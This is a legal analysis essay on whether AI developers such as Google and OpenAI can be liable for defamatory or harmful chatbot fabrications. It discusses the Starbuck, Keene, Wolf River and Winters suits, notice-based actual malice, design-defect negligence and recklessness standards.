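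The first possibility requires that Google's models were already making the same statements when the letters were sent, because both letters predate all 22 outputs. The models may already have been making some of them. In 2025 a woman asked Starbuck about assault accusations that a member of her mothers' group had read in an AI-generated biography, but he does not say in which month. It is harder to believe that the models had already made all 22 statements, because Gemma and Gemini kept inventing new accusers and incidents. If the letters contained only a general complaint that Google's models were defaming him, they gave the company much less knowledge than R.R.'s report would.

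Adams also considered the reports of 2023 and 2024, even though they concerned a different accusation and an earlier product. Google had combined Bard with Gemini, so the two might share what she called "a defamatory design". She added that inventing sources can support a finding of actual malice, and that courts have sometimes inferred malice from a refusal to retract. Google relied on *Walters*, but Cason decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence. Google's disclaimers were not part of the complaint, so Adams could not tell what users had seen.

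Google objected that the letters had gone to its legal department, not to the engineers responsible for the models. Adams found no binding decision that required Starbuck to notify those engineers directly. She also was not convinced that the legal department falls outside the group responsible for policing the output, since creating and managing such a system is a team effort. But she did not hold that a lawyer's knowledge is enough. Starbuck must eventually prove that the people responsible acted with actual malice, which will require evidence of who they are and whether the letters reached them.

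Adams's wording may matter in later cases because she asked about the people responsible for policing publications, while *Sullivan* referred to those responsible for the publication itself. At a newspaper, that meant the people who accepted and approved the advertisement. No employee approves a chatbot's answers, so if the bring-home requirement covered only people who approve them, a report could never satisfy it. If the requirement also covers people whose job is to stop false answers, Volokh's theory can work.

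The ruling is a weak precedent on fault. In a discussion recorded six days later, Volokh and Bambauer (2026) addressed Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules". Claims Journal (2026) reported that Adams left the novel questions about AI undecided. She held only that Starbuck might be able to prove his case.

### The chatbot's account of its own bias

Starbuck also relies on Gemini's output about itself. In September 2025, its responses to prompts included claims that its falsehoods about him came from "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google executives disagree politically, and that it had delivered false information about him to approximately 2,843,917 users. Google answered that Starbuck could not describe its models as habitual fabricators and then ask the court to believe them on these points. Google also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced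 the supposed admission.

Adams would not disregard either statement. She inferred from the number of users that people other than Starbuck had received the 22 outputs. As for the alleged bias, she held that she could not yet rule out that the model "can review and understand its own programming" and had described it accurately. If so, Google would have defamed Starbuck deliberately. She called the theory sensational and left it for the parties to investigate. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) adopts her word "sensational" for this way of proving actual malice.

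The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) calls the chatbot's statements "red herrings", neither admissions by Google nor evidence of what happened. Actual malice has to exist in the company, not in the model. Volokh took the reports of falsehood more seriously, writing that it might be enough for actual malice if Starbuck could prove that executives and lawyers knew of the false statements and Google continued to publish them.

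Volokh is probably right about the chatbot. A language model produces text that is likely to follow the prompt, and it has no information about executives' motives or how many users saw a claim unless somebody supplied it. Starbuck's own complaint contains a good reason to doubt a chatbot's statements about what Google knew and did. In 2023 Bard generated a response stating that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to him, which he says never happened.

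Starbuck offers somewhat better evidence of bias by comparing two of Bard's responses. Bard produced arguments for executing him but refused to argue that "AOC", the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, should be put to death for offending people. One pair of prompts proves little, especially if their wording differed, but anyone could repeat the comparison with many people from both parties. Google's instructions and training records would be even better evidence. If they showed that employees had set out to disparage Starbuck, he would not need to prove notice, because those employees would have known what they were doing from the start.

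The prompts also matter because a user may be trying to elicit a false claim. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson's reply that "if you're creative enough", you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. Volokh similarly distinguishes people who might have believed the accusations from people who were investigating them and already knew they were fabricated.

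### Keene's complaints and Google's apologies

James Keene's suit is closer to Volokh's example, because he alleges that Google agreed the statements were wrong. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. He later wrote a memoir that became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

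Reason reports Keene's allegations from a September 14, 2026 decision by Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois. Keene says that between May 24 and June 27, 2025, AI Overviews, the summaries that Google adds to its search results, stated that he was serving life without parole. One added that this was for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of this. Google's system may have confused him with Hall. Keene complained on May 27, May 31 and after June 27. He alleges that each time, Google apologised and attributed the statement to an error by its AI.

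Durkin let the claim proceed on three of four overviews. Google argued that nobody would take them as statements of fact, because a disclaimer warns of mistakes and users can follow the link to Wikipedia. Durkin held that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer appeared, since test searches by Keene's lawyer had not shown one. He also held that linking to a correct source does not undo a false summary. He distinguished *Walters* because a journalist who asks a chatbot to summarise a document and sees several signs that it is failing is in a different position from someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine to find a fact.

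Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only on certain matters, and that he must prove actual malice. His claim had to meet the stricter federal pleading standard, so its survival is somewhat more significant than that of Starbuck's claim. But Judges Durkin and Adams were both ruling on motions to dismiss, and neither found Google at fault.

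Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026, adding false statements that he dates to the previous four months. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that on June 15, 2026, Google again said in an overview that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. In another overview in July, Google called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in September it described him as a former drug kingpin who had been sentenced for a weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. He argues that Google failed to take reasonable steps for seventeen months and that this shows actual malice.

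If he can prove the apologies, Google can hardly maintain that nobody there knew the statement was false, a question that Starbuck's evidence leaves open. The apologies don't establish which employee knew or what Google did next. If an employee apologised and closed the complaint without telling anyone who could act on it, Google was careless, but the people responsible for AI Overviews may still not have known. If those people knew and tried a filter that failed, that also looks more like negligence than malice. Volokh's theory applies most clearly if they knew the life sentence was invented, could have blocked it, and did not try.

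### How far one report reaches

The June 2026 statement is the easiest of Keene's new examples because it repeats an overview from a year earlier almost word for word. A paraphrase should be treated the same way. Google learned from Keene that he is not in prison, which makes "behind bars for life" as false as "serving a life sentence". A newspaper that had received the same correction could not excuse a second story by saying that it used different words.

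The gun accusation is different because a report about an invented life sentence contains no information about guns. Keene really was convicted in a drug case, so an employee might think the new claim more plausible than the old one. Under Volokh's theory, Keene would need to report the gun accusation separately. Someone whom a model keeps accusing of new crimes could have to keep reporting falsehoods indefinitely.

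Repeated reports, however, can reveal a pattern. Suppose that after several complaints a developer asks its model 100 times, in neutral words, whether Starbuck has a criminal record, and the model invents a record in 80 of its answers. The developer then has good reason to think that the next crime the model attributes to him will also be invented, even though it can't predict which crime. This is still aggregate knowledge, but it covers such a narrow set of questions that it comes close to the awareness of probable falsity that *Garrison* requires. Starbuck's letters might have led to such knowledge if they described a pattern and someone responsible looked into it. Counting this as knowledge would extend Volokh's theory, since his filter blocks only particular assertions.

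It would also call for a broader remedy, such as having the model decline questions about crimes by that person, or answer them only when it can quote a real source. Users might then lose true information. For example, a politician with a real conviction would have an incentive to report false accusations in the hope that the developer would block the whole subject.

An old report can remain useful after a developer replaces the model. Volokh's filter works on the finished answer, so the developer can keep the filter's table when the model changes. Actual malice is harder to prove across versions, because the employees who read an early complaint may leave before a later model produces a similar falsehood. Sonnenberg, for example, submitted her resignation about eighteen months before the first of the 22 outputs. Under *Sullivan*, an old email in the company's files does not show that the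 people now responsible know what it contains.

Downloadable models are a more serious problem, because a developer can filter only what passes through its own systems. In a November letter to Pichai, Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) complained that Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, only after others had built the model into hundreds of applications. In an earlier letter, she had objected to Gemma's false claims that Starbuck was accused of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. Google cannot filter the output of copies that run elsewhere, and the companies running them may never have received a report.

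### Whether blocking works

Blackburn also reported that Gemini, unlike Gemma, did not fabricate charges when asked whether she had been accused of rape. She concluded from this that Google knows how to prevent such falsehoods. One answer from one other model is weak evidence for that, and Starbuck attributes similar fabrications to Gemini. The difference between the two answers does suggest that a company's models need not all produce the same falsehood.

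Neither lawsuit has yet produced evidence of how well a filter would work. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority requiring a complaint to include this. Google allegedly repeated the claim about Butner in a nearly identical sentence after a year and three complaints. Such a sentence is the easiest kind for a filter to catch, so the repetition would suggest that blocking works poorly, but only if Google had tried to block the claim.

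Even a good filter misses some errors. Suppose a model would repeat a reported accusation in 1,000 answers a month and the filter catches 95% of them. Fifty answers still reach users, and the developer knows that some will, though not which ones. The developer again has aggregate knowledge, this time about a claim it knows to be false. Volokh avoids this problem by holding that reasonable steps to block a claim protect a developer from liability for knowing defamation. Without that limit, a single report would make the developer close to strictly liable whenever the model repeated the claim.

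### What a report should contain

A developer learns more from a more detailed report. In the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), Spence Purnell, a technology policy researcher, proposes a demanding standard for these reports. The person reporting a falsehood must identify the exact prompt and output, explain why the claim is false and defamatory, and give enough context for the developer to verify this.

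Purnell's purpose differs from Volokh's. He believes Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what others post, should usually protect developers too. They would lose that protection only if the model invented a factual claim that the user had not asked for or suggested, the claimant suffered actual harm, and the developer received a sufficient report but failed to act within a reasonable time. The condition about users is meant to stop people from getting a model to make a false statement so they can sue over it.

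Requiring the exact prompt would help a developer reproduce the error. Keene could meet that requirement because he knew the search terms, but many people could not. The woman who asked Starbuck about the accusations had heard them from somebody in her group and may never have seen the prompt. Even an exact prompt may not reproduce the answer, as Walters and Riehl found when they tried the next day. It would be fairer to require the substance of the false claim, the product that generated it, and some fact that the developer can check.

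Invented sources make this checking easier. Starbuck could point out that the *Rolling Stone* article Gemma cited does not exist, and Keene could point to the Wikipedia page. An employee can verify either in minutes without establishing what the men did. A report is much harder to assess if the person writes only "this is a lie about me", particularly if the accusation concerns something that supposedly happened in private.

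Someone also has to decide which reports to believe. Purnell asks how developers should confirm who is complaining, and whether acting in time means removing the claim, adding a correction or changing the model. He notes that what is reasonable for a service handling hundreds of millions of queries a day may be impossible for a small laboratory. He also warns that if liability is too easy to establish, developers will suppress too much. Under Volokh's approach, that risk is greatest for accusations that are true but hard to confirm, because deleting them is cheaper than investigating and the developer is unlikely to be sued for it.

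### People who never find out

The subject of a false newspaper story will often hear about it because many people read the same text, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. Starbuck learned of the biography because one woman was willing to ask him an embarrassing question. An employer who reads a similar answer about a job applicant may choose someone else, and the applicant won't know there was a falsehood to report.

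Searching for one's own name only partly solves the problem, because answers vary with the wording of the question and with the model. Being well known also makes it easier to get a developer's attention. A Google employee contacted Starbuck on the day of his first post on X, which few private people could expect. If models fabricate more about people who rarely appear in their training text, those most likely to need this remedy are among the least able to use it.

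Under this theory, people harmed before the first report also get no compensation, however many people read the falsehood. In most cases, though, private plaintiffs need only prove negligence, and ignoring a clear report would be strong evidence of it. But a person who learns of a fabrication only after losing a job has to show that the developer had been careless in releasing the model or choosing its safeguards.

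## The view that a known error rate can make release negligent

In most states, a private plaintiff can sue for negligence over a fabrication that nobody had reported to the developer. The court considers what risk the developer could foresee and whether it took reasonable care to reduce that risk. If a carmaker knows that one in ten thousand of its brakes will fail and could have built safer ones at a reasonable price, not knowing which brakes will fail is no defence. A developer that has measured its model's fabrication rate can similarly foresee the harm without knowing who will suffer it.

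Negligence also avoids the timing problem that makes actual malice hard to apply. A court can judge earlier decisions, such as which safeguards to build and when to release the model, by what people at the company knew or should have known about the model's output as a whole.

### Fabrication as a design defect

Volokh develops this view by comparing language models to badly designed products. In one of his examples on The Volokh Conspiracy, a company, OpenRecords, runs CheckBKG, a program that looks up people's court records. When a user enters the name Jack Schmack, the program reports someone else's conviction for child molestation and adds made-up quotations from the indictment. Volokh thinks Schmack might win a negligence claim even if he had never complained to the company, provided he is not a public figure. Schmack would have to show that OpenRecords carelessly used algorithms that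 created an unreasonable risk of error, when "a reasonably effective and less harmful alternative was available".

Product law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where one unit comes out wrong, from a design defect, where every unit follows a plan that is too dangerous. Fabrication is more like a design defect, because the same model produces the good answers and the bad ones, and its tendency to fabricate comes from how the developer built and trained it. A fabrication may look like a manufacturing defect, since most of the model's answers are fine. Treating fabrication as a design defect raises the question of what else the developer could have built.

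In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh reports that in many of his tests, most of the quotations that a chatbot attributed to particular people or sources were wrong. His main suggestion is that a program check whether each quotation in an answer exists in the model's training data. If that is infeasible, the model could stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals. Readers take quotation marks to mean that somebody really said the words, and users would lose little if the marks were dropped from unreliable quotations. Volokh was testing 2023 chatbots, though, and the more accurate a model's quotations become, the more users would lose if it stopped marking them.

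He also suggests having the model recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. When he asked GPT-4 for law professors who had been convicted of crimes, it named a real professor and claimed that the professor had faced allegations of plagiarism. It apologised and withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail, but most users would never have asked. One retraction is also weak evidence that rechecking works, because a model may withdraw true statements too when a user questions them. A plaintiff would want to know how often the model withdraws false statements and how often it withdraws true ones.

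*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) considers other options for developers, including changes to training, models that decline to answer when they don't know, and retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and bases its answer on them. It also considers "quotes only" systems, which reproduce passages from sources. Such a system could not invent an embezzlement charge, but it could still attach a real one to the wrong person, and it could not write a summary.

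The legal scholar Nina Brown defines a defect more broadly. According to Margot Kaminski's 2024 review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell, Brown argues that a design could be defective if it made defamatory statements likely. Her examples include training a model on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and failing to take steps against hallucination. In each example, the developer could have acted differently. Without that element, her definition would be close to Walters's argument that releasing a model that fabricates is negligent in itself.

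Whether a company considered a risk can also be evidence. Volokh points out that OpenAI's roughly 100-page report on GPT-4 covers hate speech and advice on self-harm but never mentions libel, defamation or reputation. He cites the California decision *Gonzalez v. Autoliv* (2007), which treated a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury as evidence of a design defect. The omission in OpenAI's report is limited evidence, because a developer that reduces fabrication in general also reduces fabrication about people.

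### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

A standard way to decide whether a precaution was reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. When a precaution only reduces the risk, the comparison is between its cost and the expected harm it prevents.

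The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model produces 24,000 defamatory answers a year. Most do no measurable damage, because readers don't believe them or never act on them, but 1% cause an average loss of $20,000. A filter would stop 70% of the defamatory answers.

Expected harm: 24,000 × 1% × $20,000 = $4.8 million a year

Harm the filter prevents: 70% × $4.8 million = $3.36 million a year

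If the filter costs $2 million a year, the developer is negligent to leave it out. But a filter also deletes some true statements, and the value of those lost answers to users is part of its cost. If that brings the total to $5 million, the developer can reasonably leave the filter out.

The developer can make this calculation with aggregate knowledge alone, without knowing which 240 answers will cause a loss. But it needs to know the share of defamatory answers that cause a loss as well as the fabrication rate. If that share were only 0.5%, the filter would prevent $1.68 million of harm, and leaving out a $2 million filter would be reasonable. A developer can test how often its model fabricates, but it is much harder to find out how often a reader believes a fabrication and acts on it, so lawyers on each side could choose plausible numbers that led to opposite results.

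### Why this need not be strict liability

The filter example shows why Cason's strict-liability objection in *Walters* doesn't apply to a plaintiff who identifies a particular precaution. After a developer installs the $2 million filter and releases its model, the model still produces 7,200 defamatory answers a year, with an expected harm of $1.44 million. A second filter that caught 70% of those would prevent about $1 million of harm. If it also cost $2 million, the developer would not be negligent for leaving it out, so people harmed by the remaining answers would recover nothing for negligence, even though the developer expected those answers. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate them.

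Product liability for a defective design can also depend on something close to negligence, although people often associate product liability with liability regardless of fault, as Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* does. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that in 1998 the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, guidance that judges often follow closely, moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test, under which a court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. States differ in how far they follow that test. In defamation, *Gertz* requires fault in any case, at least on matters of public concern, which is presumably why Volokh writes of negligent design.

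On Hand's approach, releasing a general-purpose chatbot will almost never be negligent in itself, because withholding it would deprive users of all the good it does them. A negligence claim about one feature is more plausible. If a developer knew that its model was usually wrong about the criminal records of obscure people, having it decline those questions would be a small burden, since users would lose almost nothing by not getting answers that are mostly false.

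Kaminski doubts that the Supreme Court would accept the product approach. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind so that people would not hold back lawful speech for fear of breaking the law. She describes Brown's proposal as something of a "hack" around actual malice. Her objection is strong if a public figure tries to use product law to avoid *Sullivan*, but weaker against a private plaintiff, because *Gertz* already allows states to impose liability for negligent falsehoods.

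Volokh raises a harder objection in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. The Court in *Gertz* had individual news stories in mind. A reporter writing about a private person can check the story with extra care, and one writing about a senator knows that negligence will not lead to liability. A developer may be unable to treat the two cases differently, because its model probably can't reliably tell who is a public figure. Precautions meant to protect private people would then also weaken the model's answers about politicians, the speech that *Sullivan* was meant to protect.

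How serious this objection is depends on the precaution. Removing false quotations doesn't reduce the accurate information users can get about a senator, but refusing all questions about crime does. Volokh similarly finds the objection strongest when liability goes beyond failures such as not checking quotations or web addresses. He also quotes Justice Byron White's observation that other businesses have to pay for the damage they do. Volokh thinks this is at least a reasonable argument about AI companies, whether or not it holds for the press.

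### Proving that a better design was available

A plaintiff relying on this view has to show that a safer design was feasible, which usually requires expert testimony and evidence from the developer's tests. Walters offered neither. Volokh accepts that some claims will fail because the alternative design would not have worked or would have made the model much less useful.

He also worries about mistakes in the other direction. Jurors may struggle to tell good expert evidence from bad, and may decide that even the best possible design was unreasonable because it defamed the person in front of them. Developers would then limit what their models write about real people, including true statements. A new competitor might not be able to pay for the lawyers, insurance and occasional verdicts that a large company can. In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he acknowledges that negligence law balances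 losses against gains in theory but may be too unpredictable to do it well. Still, he points out that courts allow design claims against many other industries, including makers of driverless cars, despite the same worries.

In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves propose replacing the open-ended inquiry into design with a short list of duties. They argue that the law should leave "breathing space" for hallucinations, as it does for some human mistakes. Developers would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and keep records of searches for a limited time. A developer that did both would have only the limited liability of a distributor, such as a bookshop.

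This would make liability much easier to predict, and the records would help plaintiffs prove who saw a falsehood. But a developer could meet both duties while leaving out a cheap filter that would have prevented most of the harm. The proposal is most attractive if courts prove bad at judging designs. There is little evidence on that yet because, as Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* reports, most suits over false chatbot claims about people have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement.

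### Standards set by the largest firms

The easiest way to show that a precaution is feasible is to find a competitor that already uses it. But if none of the large companies that set industry practice checks quotations, a court that looks only at that practice will conclude that a reasonable developer doesn't check them either.

American courts can find a company negligent for omitting a precaution that few in its industry take. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a filter that no large developer has installed.

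Whether a court accepts this view may depend on how it classifies the developer. Product cases generally follow *The T.J. Hooper* in treating custom as evidence that a jury can reject. Courts give custom more weight when they judge members of a profession, and in *Walters*, Cason compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher using the skill normal in its profession. Volokh's analogy therefore also helps plaintiffs by giving them an argument for treating the developer as a manufacturer.

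Custom can also work against small developers. Suppose the largest companies all adopt a filter that costs $2 million a year. For a start-up whose model produces only a hundredth as many defamatory answers, the same filter would prevent about $34,000 of harm. Under Hand's formula, the start-up would not be negligent for going without the filter, but a jury that treated the large companies' practice as the standard might find that it was.

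### Proving that the omission caused the loss

The law professor John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, finds most of the analysis persuasive, including the negligence route, but thinks plaintiffs will win less often than Volokh supposes. He says a private person has a strong claim if they can prove that an employer rejected their job application after a chatbot made up something defamatory about them. Another private person, who hears from a friend that a certain question produces a defamatory answer but doesn't know whether any neighbour or colleague has seen it, would struggle to prove causation and damages even with proof of fault. Goldberg adds that a prominent disclaimer may make judges and juries sceptical that anybody relied on the answer.

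Courts may also be moving away from awarding damages without proof of harm. Goldberg cites a 2023 draft of a new Restatement that would give some defamation plaintiffs only a nominal sum unless they had specific evidence of reputational harm. This matters more for chatbots than for newspapers, since a newspaper's readership makes some harm likely.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that someone believed the falsehood and that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the false statement. A filter that stops 70% of defamatory answers would more likely than not have stopped any given one. Suppose instead that the only available filter stops 40% and costs $1 million. In the invented example it would prevent $1.92 million of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent, but there is a 60% chance that it would have missed any particular plaintiff's answer. If the percentage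 were the only evidence, every plaintiff would lose and the negligent developer would pay nothing.

Plaintiffs could avoid this if the chatbot's answer was saved. An expert could run the proposed filter on the exact text and see whether it catches the accusation, which is a more direct test than most accident cases allow. The duty to keep records that Lidsky and Daves describe is therefore more valuable than it first appears. Without a record, a plaintiff may have only a witness's memory of what the chatbot wrote.

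Goldberg expects some of these obstacles to come from politics. Congress passed Section 230 in the 1990s in response to a few hints that internet companies might be liable, and he thinks a few large judgments over AI output could lead to similar protection. He considers it more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much, which is Volokh's worry.

### Wolf River Electric's suit against Google

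The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric has much of the evidence of harm that Goldberg's second plaintiff lacks. According to the complaint served with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), in September 2024 employees found Google search results stating that the Minnesota Attorney General was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. No such suit existed. Google's autocomplete also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit", which led people to more false summaries. One implied that the company was among firms whose settlements had returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

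The first summary cited four sources. Two of them, a publication by the Attorney General and a local news story, concerned a real 2022 suit against other solar businesses and did not mention Wolf River. The company alleges that the other two, a *Star Tribune* article and a customer review, did not report any suit against it. The false summaries also gave conflicting dates for the suit, 2022 in one and March 2024 in another.

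These facts fit the design theory well. Google's system had already found the pages it cited, so a program could have checked whether any of them supported the claim that the Attorney General had sued Wolf River. Even a simple search for the company's name would have ruled out two of the four pages. Such a program would be similar to Volokh's quotation check, but for citations. Wolf River would still have to show that the check works across the wide range of things people search for, without removing too many accurate summaries. The case is also a reason not to treat retrieval as a complete solution, because links to real pages may have made the false claim more convincing.

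The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's suit against Google as considerably stronger than some earlier cases, because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. In March 2025, one customer raised the search results with the company and then cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though the chief executive had assured the customer that the claims were false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at roughly $110–210 million. It will have to prove that Google's summaries caused those losses, which is much easier for a contract lost with a named customer than for a general fall in sales. Wolf River has also claimed presumed damages, but if the case involves a matter of public concern, *Gertz* allows those only with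 proof of actual malice.

Negligence may not be enough. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a corporation suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest. Google could argue that a state lawsuit over sales practices is such a matter and that its search summaries deserve the same protection as the press. The Volokh Conspiracy reported that four Wolf River officers, whom some summaries also named, have joined the suit. The rule for corporations would not apply to them as individuals. The plaintiffs may also be able to argue that Google had notice of the errors. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that Wolf River's executives tried without success to correct the results using Google's tools.

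No court has yet ruled on any of this. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline. Google had thirty days to move the case after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake, and the plaintiff's letter of March 2025 had already put its losses far above that. The Volokh Conspiracy, which follows these suits, had reported no later ruling by mid-November 2026.

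### False claims that cause physical harm

A fabricated statement can also injure its reader. The main precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. It also rejected their negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* notes that the court relied partly on the First Amendment and that there is little other case law on the question.

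The law professor Jane Bambauer focuses on duty in "Negligent AI Speech" (2023). In her introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she explains that if a court finds no duty, the claim fails early even if the plaintiff could prove carelessness and harm. A measured fabrication rate would then be irrelevant. In a summary of the essay, also titled *Negligent AI Speech*, James quotes her view that courts should probably begin by treating AI output like search results or mass media. Under *Winter*, that would usually mean no liability.

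Bambauer also considers analogies that would demand more of developers. A chatbot that gives medical or legal advice might resemble a professional, who owes clients a higher duty of care. Or a court might compare the developer to the parent of a "precocious" child who gets into trouble. Bambauer calls this comparison strained, but according to Kaminski's review, it could lead courts to consider how the developer finds and corrects recurring harms, much as they would under Volokh's approach. Bambauer concludes that existing duty rules could deter too much or too little, depending on which analogy courts choose.

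*Winter* may also help developers less than it seems to. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia, whereas a developer builds the system that writes the answer. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too.

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026, and his suit will test these arguments. According to Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, he alleges that he exchanged hundreds of messages with ChatGPT in 2025 about recurring dizziness. He says it told him to rest in a recliner and said the matter would not be urgent until he had had eight to ten episodes. In July, he alleges, a blood clot blocked a major artery in his lung and nearly killed him. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in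 Health Care* reports that his doctors blamed prolonged immobility from following the advice. His eight claims include negligent design and strict liability for a defective design.

Causation should be easier to prove here than in most defamation cases, because the injured person read the answers himself and the conversation shows what he read. Winters alleges that ChatGPT suggested seeing a doctor in one of his first conversations and never again. An obvious precaution would be to repeat that suggestion as symptoms continue, which would be far easier than filtering false statements about everyone in the world. OpenAI responds that the model had safeguards to recognise possible medical crises and encourage users to get help, so the parties may dispute how well those safeguards worked.

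The evidence of what OpenAI knew is mixed. Winters relies on the model's system card, a published safety report in which OpenAI acknowledged, before his injury, that users might become emotionally over-reliant on the model. This helps show a foreseeable risk, but it does not measure how often the model gave false medical advice. He also cites research finding that ChatGPT Health missed more than half of high-risk emergencies. OpenAI released that product in January 2026, six months after his embolism, so the finding cannot show what the company knew when ChatGPT was advising him to rest.

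## The view that releasing a model with a known error rate can be reckless

Under *Sullivan*, a public figure must prove actual malice, not just negligence. A private plaintiff must also prove actual malice to recover punitive or presumed damages if the falsehood concerns a public matter. Some plaintiffs have therefore argued that releasing a model with a known error rate shows reckless disregard of the truth, even if nobody could have identified the false answers in advance. They say the developer chose to publish millions of answers that nobody would check, knowing that some would falsely accuse real people.

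Defendants in older cases could also argue that they believed what they said. The candidate in *St. Amant* won because nobody proved that he doubted the accusation he read out. A developer can't claim to have believed an answer that no employee had seen. If reckless disregard means not caring whether a statement is true, a company that publishes without forming any belief seems to fit the phrase better than a reporter who trusted a bad source. But *St. Amant* requires serious doubts, and a person who has never considered a statement doesn't doubt it. A plaintiff has to prove doubt some other way, most likely through what the people who released the model knew about its errors.

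### Support for the view

Plaintiffs have come closer to this position than scholars have. Walters treated OpenAI's disclaimers and Altman's public remarks as proof of malice. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that Starbuck's complaint against Google quotes an answer in which Gemini described its own "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" when asked about him. A chatbot's account of itself proves very little. But alleging a high error rate on one kind of question is more useful than alleging a general tendency to err, and Starbuck could test the allegation by asking the questions and counting the errors.

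In Bloomberg Government, the White & Case lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson expect the issue to reach the courts and suggest that judges may ask whether a company was reckless in designing or deploying a model "likely to generate false statements". They list this separately from failing to correct a falsehood after notice, so release could be reckless by itself. They do not predict how judges will answer. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024), the law professor RonNell Andersen Jones expects courts to find some way to impose liability, but observes that existing fault rules are based on a human speaker's state of mind. Volokh, interviewed for the same article, again ties recklessness to ignoring a report of a specific falsehood.

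In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley mostly doubt this view. They think it unlikely that any software design could amount to reckless disregard, because courts have generally required knowledge of, or wilful blindness to, the falsity of a particular claim. But they call the question unresolved and allow that courts might "take a general approach to knowledge". Every developer would then have the required knowledge, since they all know that their models can produce falsehoods. This is a serious weakness in the broadest version of the view, because a standard that makes every developer reckless from the day it releases a model can't distinguish bad conduct from good.

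### Two meanings of recklessness

Outside defamation, recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The U.S. Supreme Court used that meaning in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the threats case that Kaminski cites against the product approach. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some of the messages imagined her death. Colorado convicted him after showing only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Court held that the state also had to prove he had some awareness that the messages could be seen as threatening, and that recklessness was enough.

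The Court's opinion in *Counterman v. Colorado*, which Ballotpedia reproduces, defines a reckless person as one who consciously disregards a "substantial [and unjustifiable] risk" of harming someone. A developer that has measured its model's fabrication rate is conscious of the risk. This aggregate knowledge might even meet the higher standard of acting knowingly, which the Court described as being aware that a result is "practically certain to follow". The developer of a popular chatbot can be practically certain that it will defame somebody.

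The test in *St. Amant* is whether the defendant doubted the truth of the statement, not whether it knew that its course of conduct was dangerous. A developer can be sure that its model will defame people this month and still have no particular reason to doubt a given answer.

A plaintiff could point out that the *Counterman* majority said a recklessness standard for threats "fits with the analysis in our defamation decisions". But the Court was deciding how much awareness a threats prosecution requires, and it did not say it was relaxing *St. Amant*. Counterman had also written each message himself. A trial judge would need much clearer direction from the Court before replacing a test that has governed defamation since 1968.

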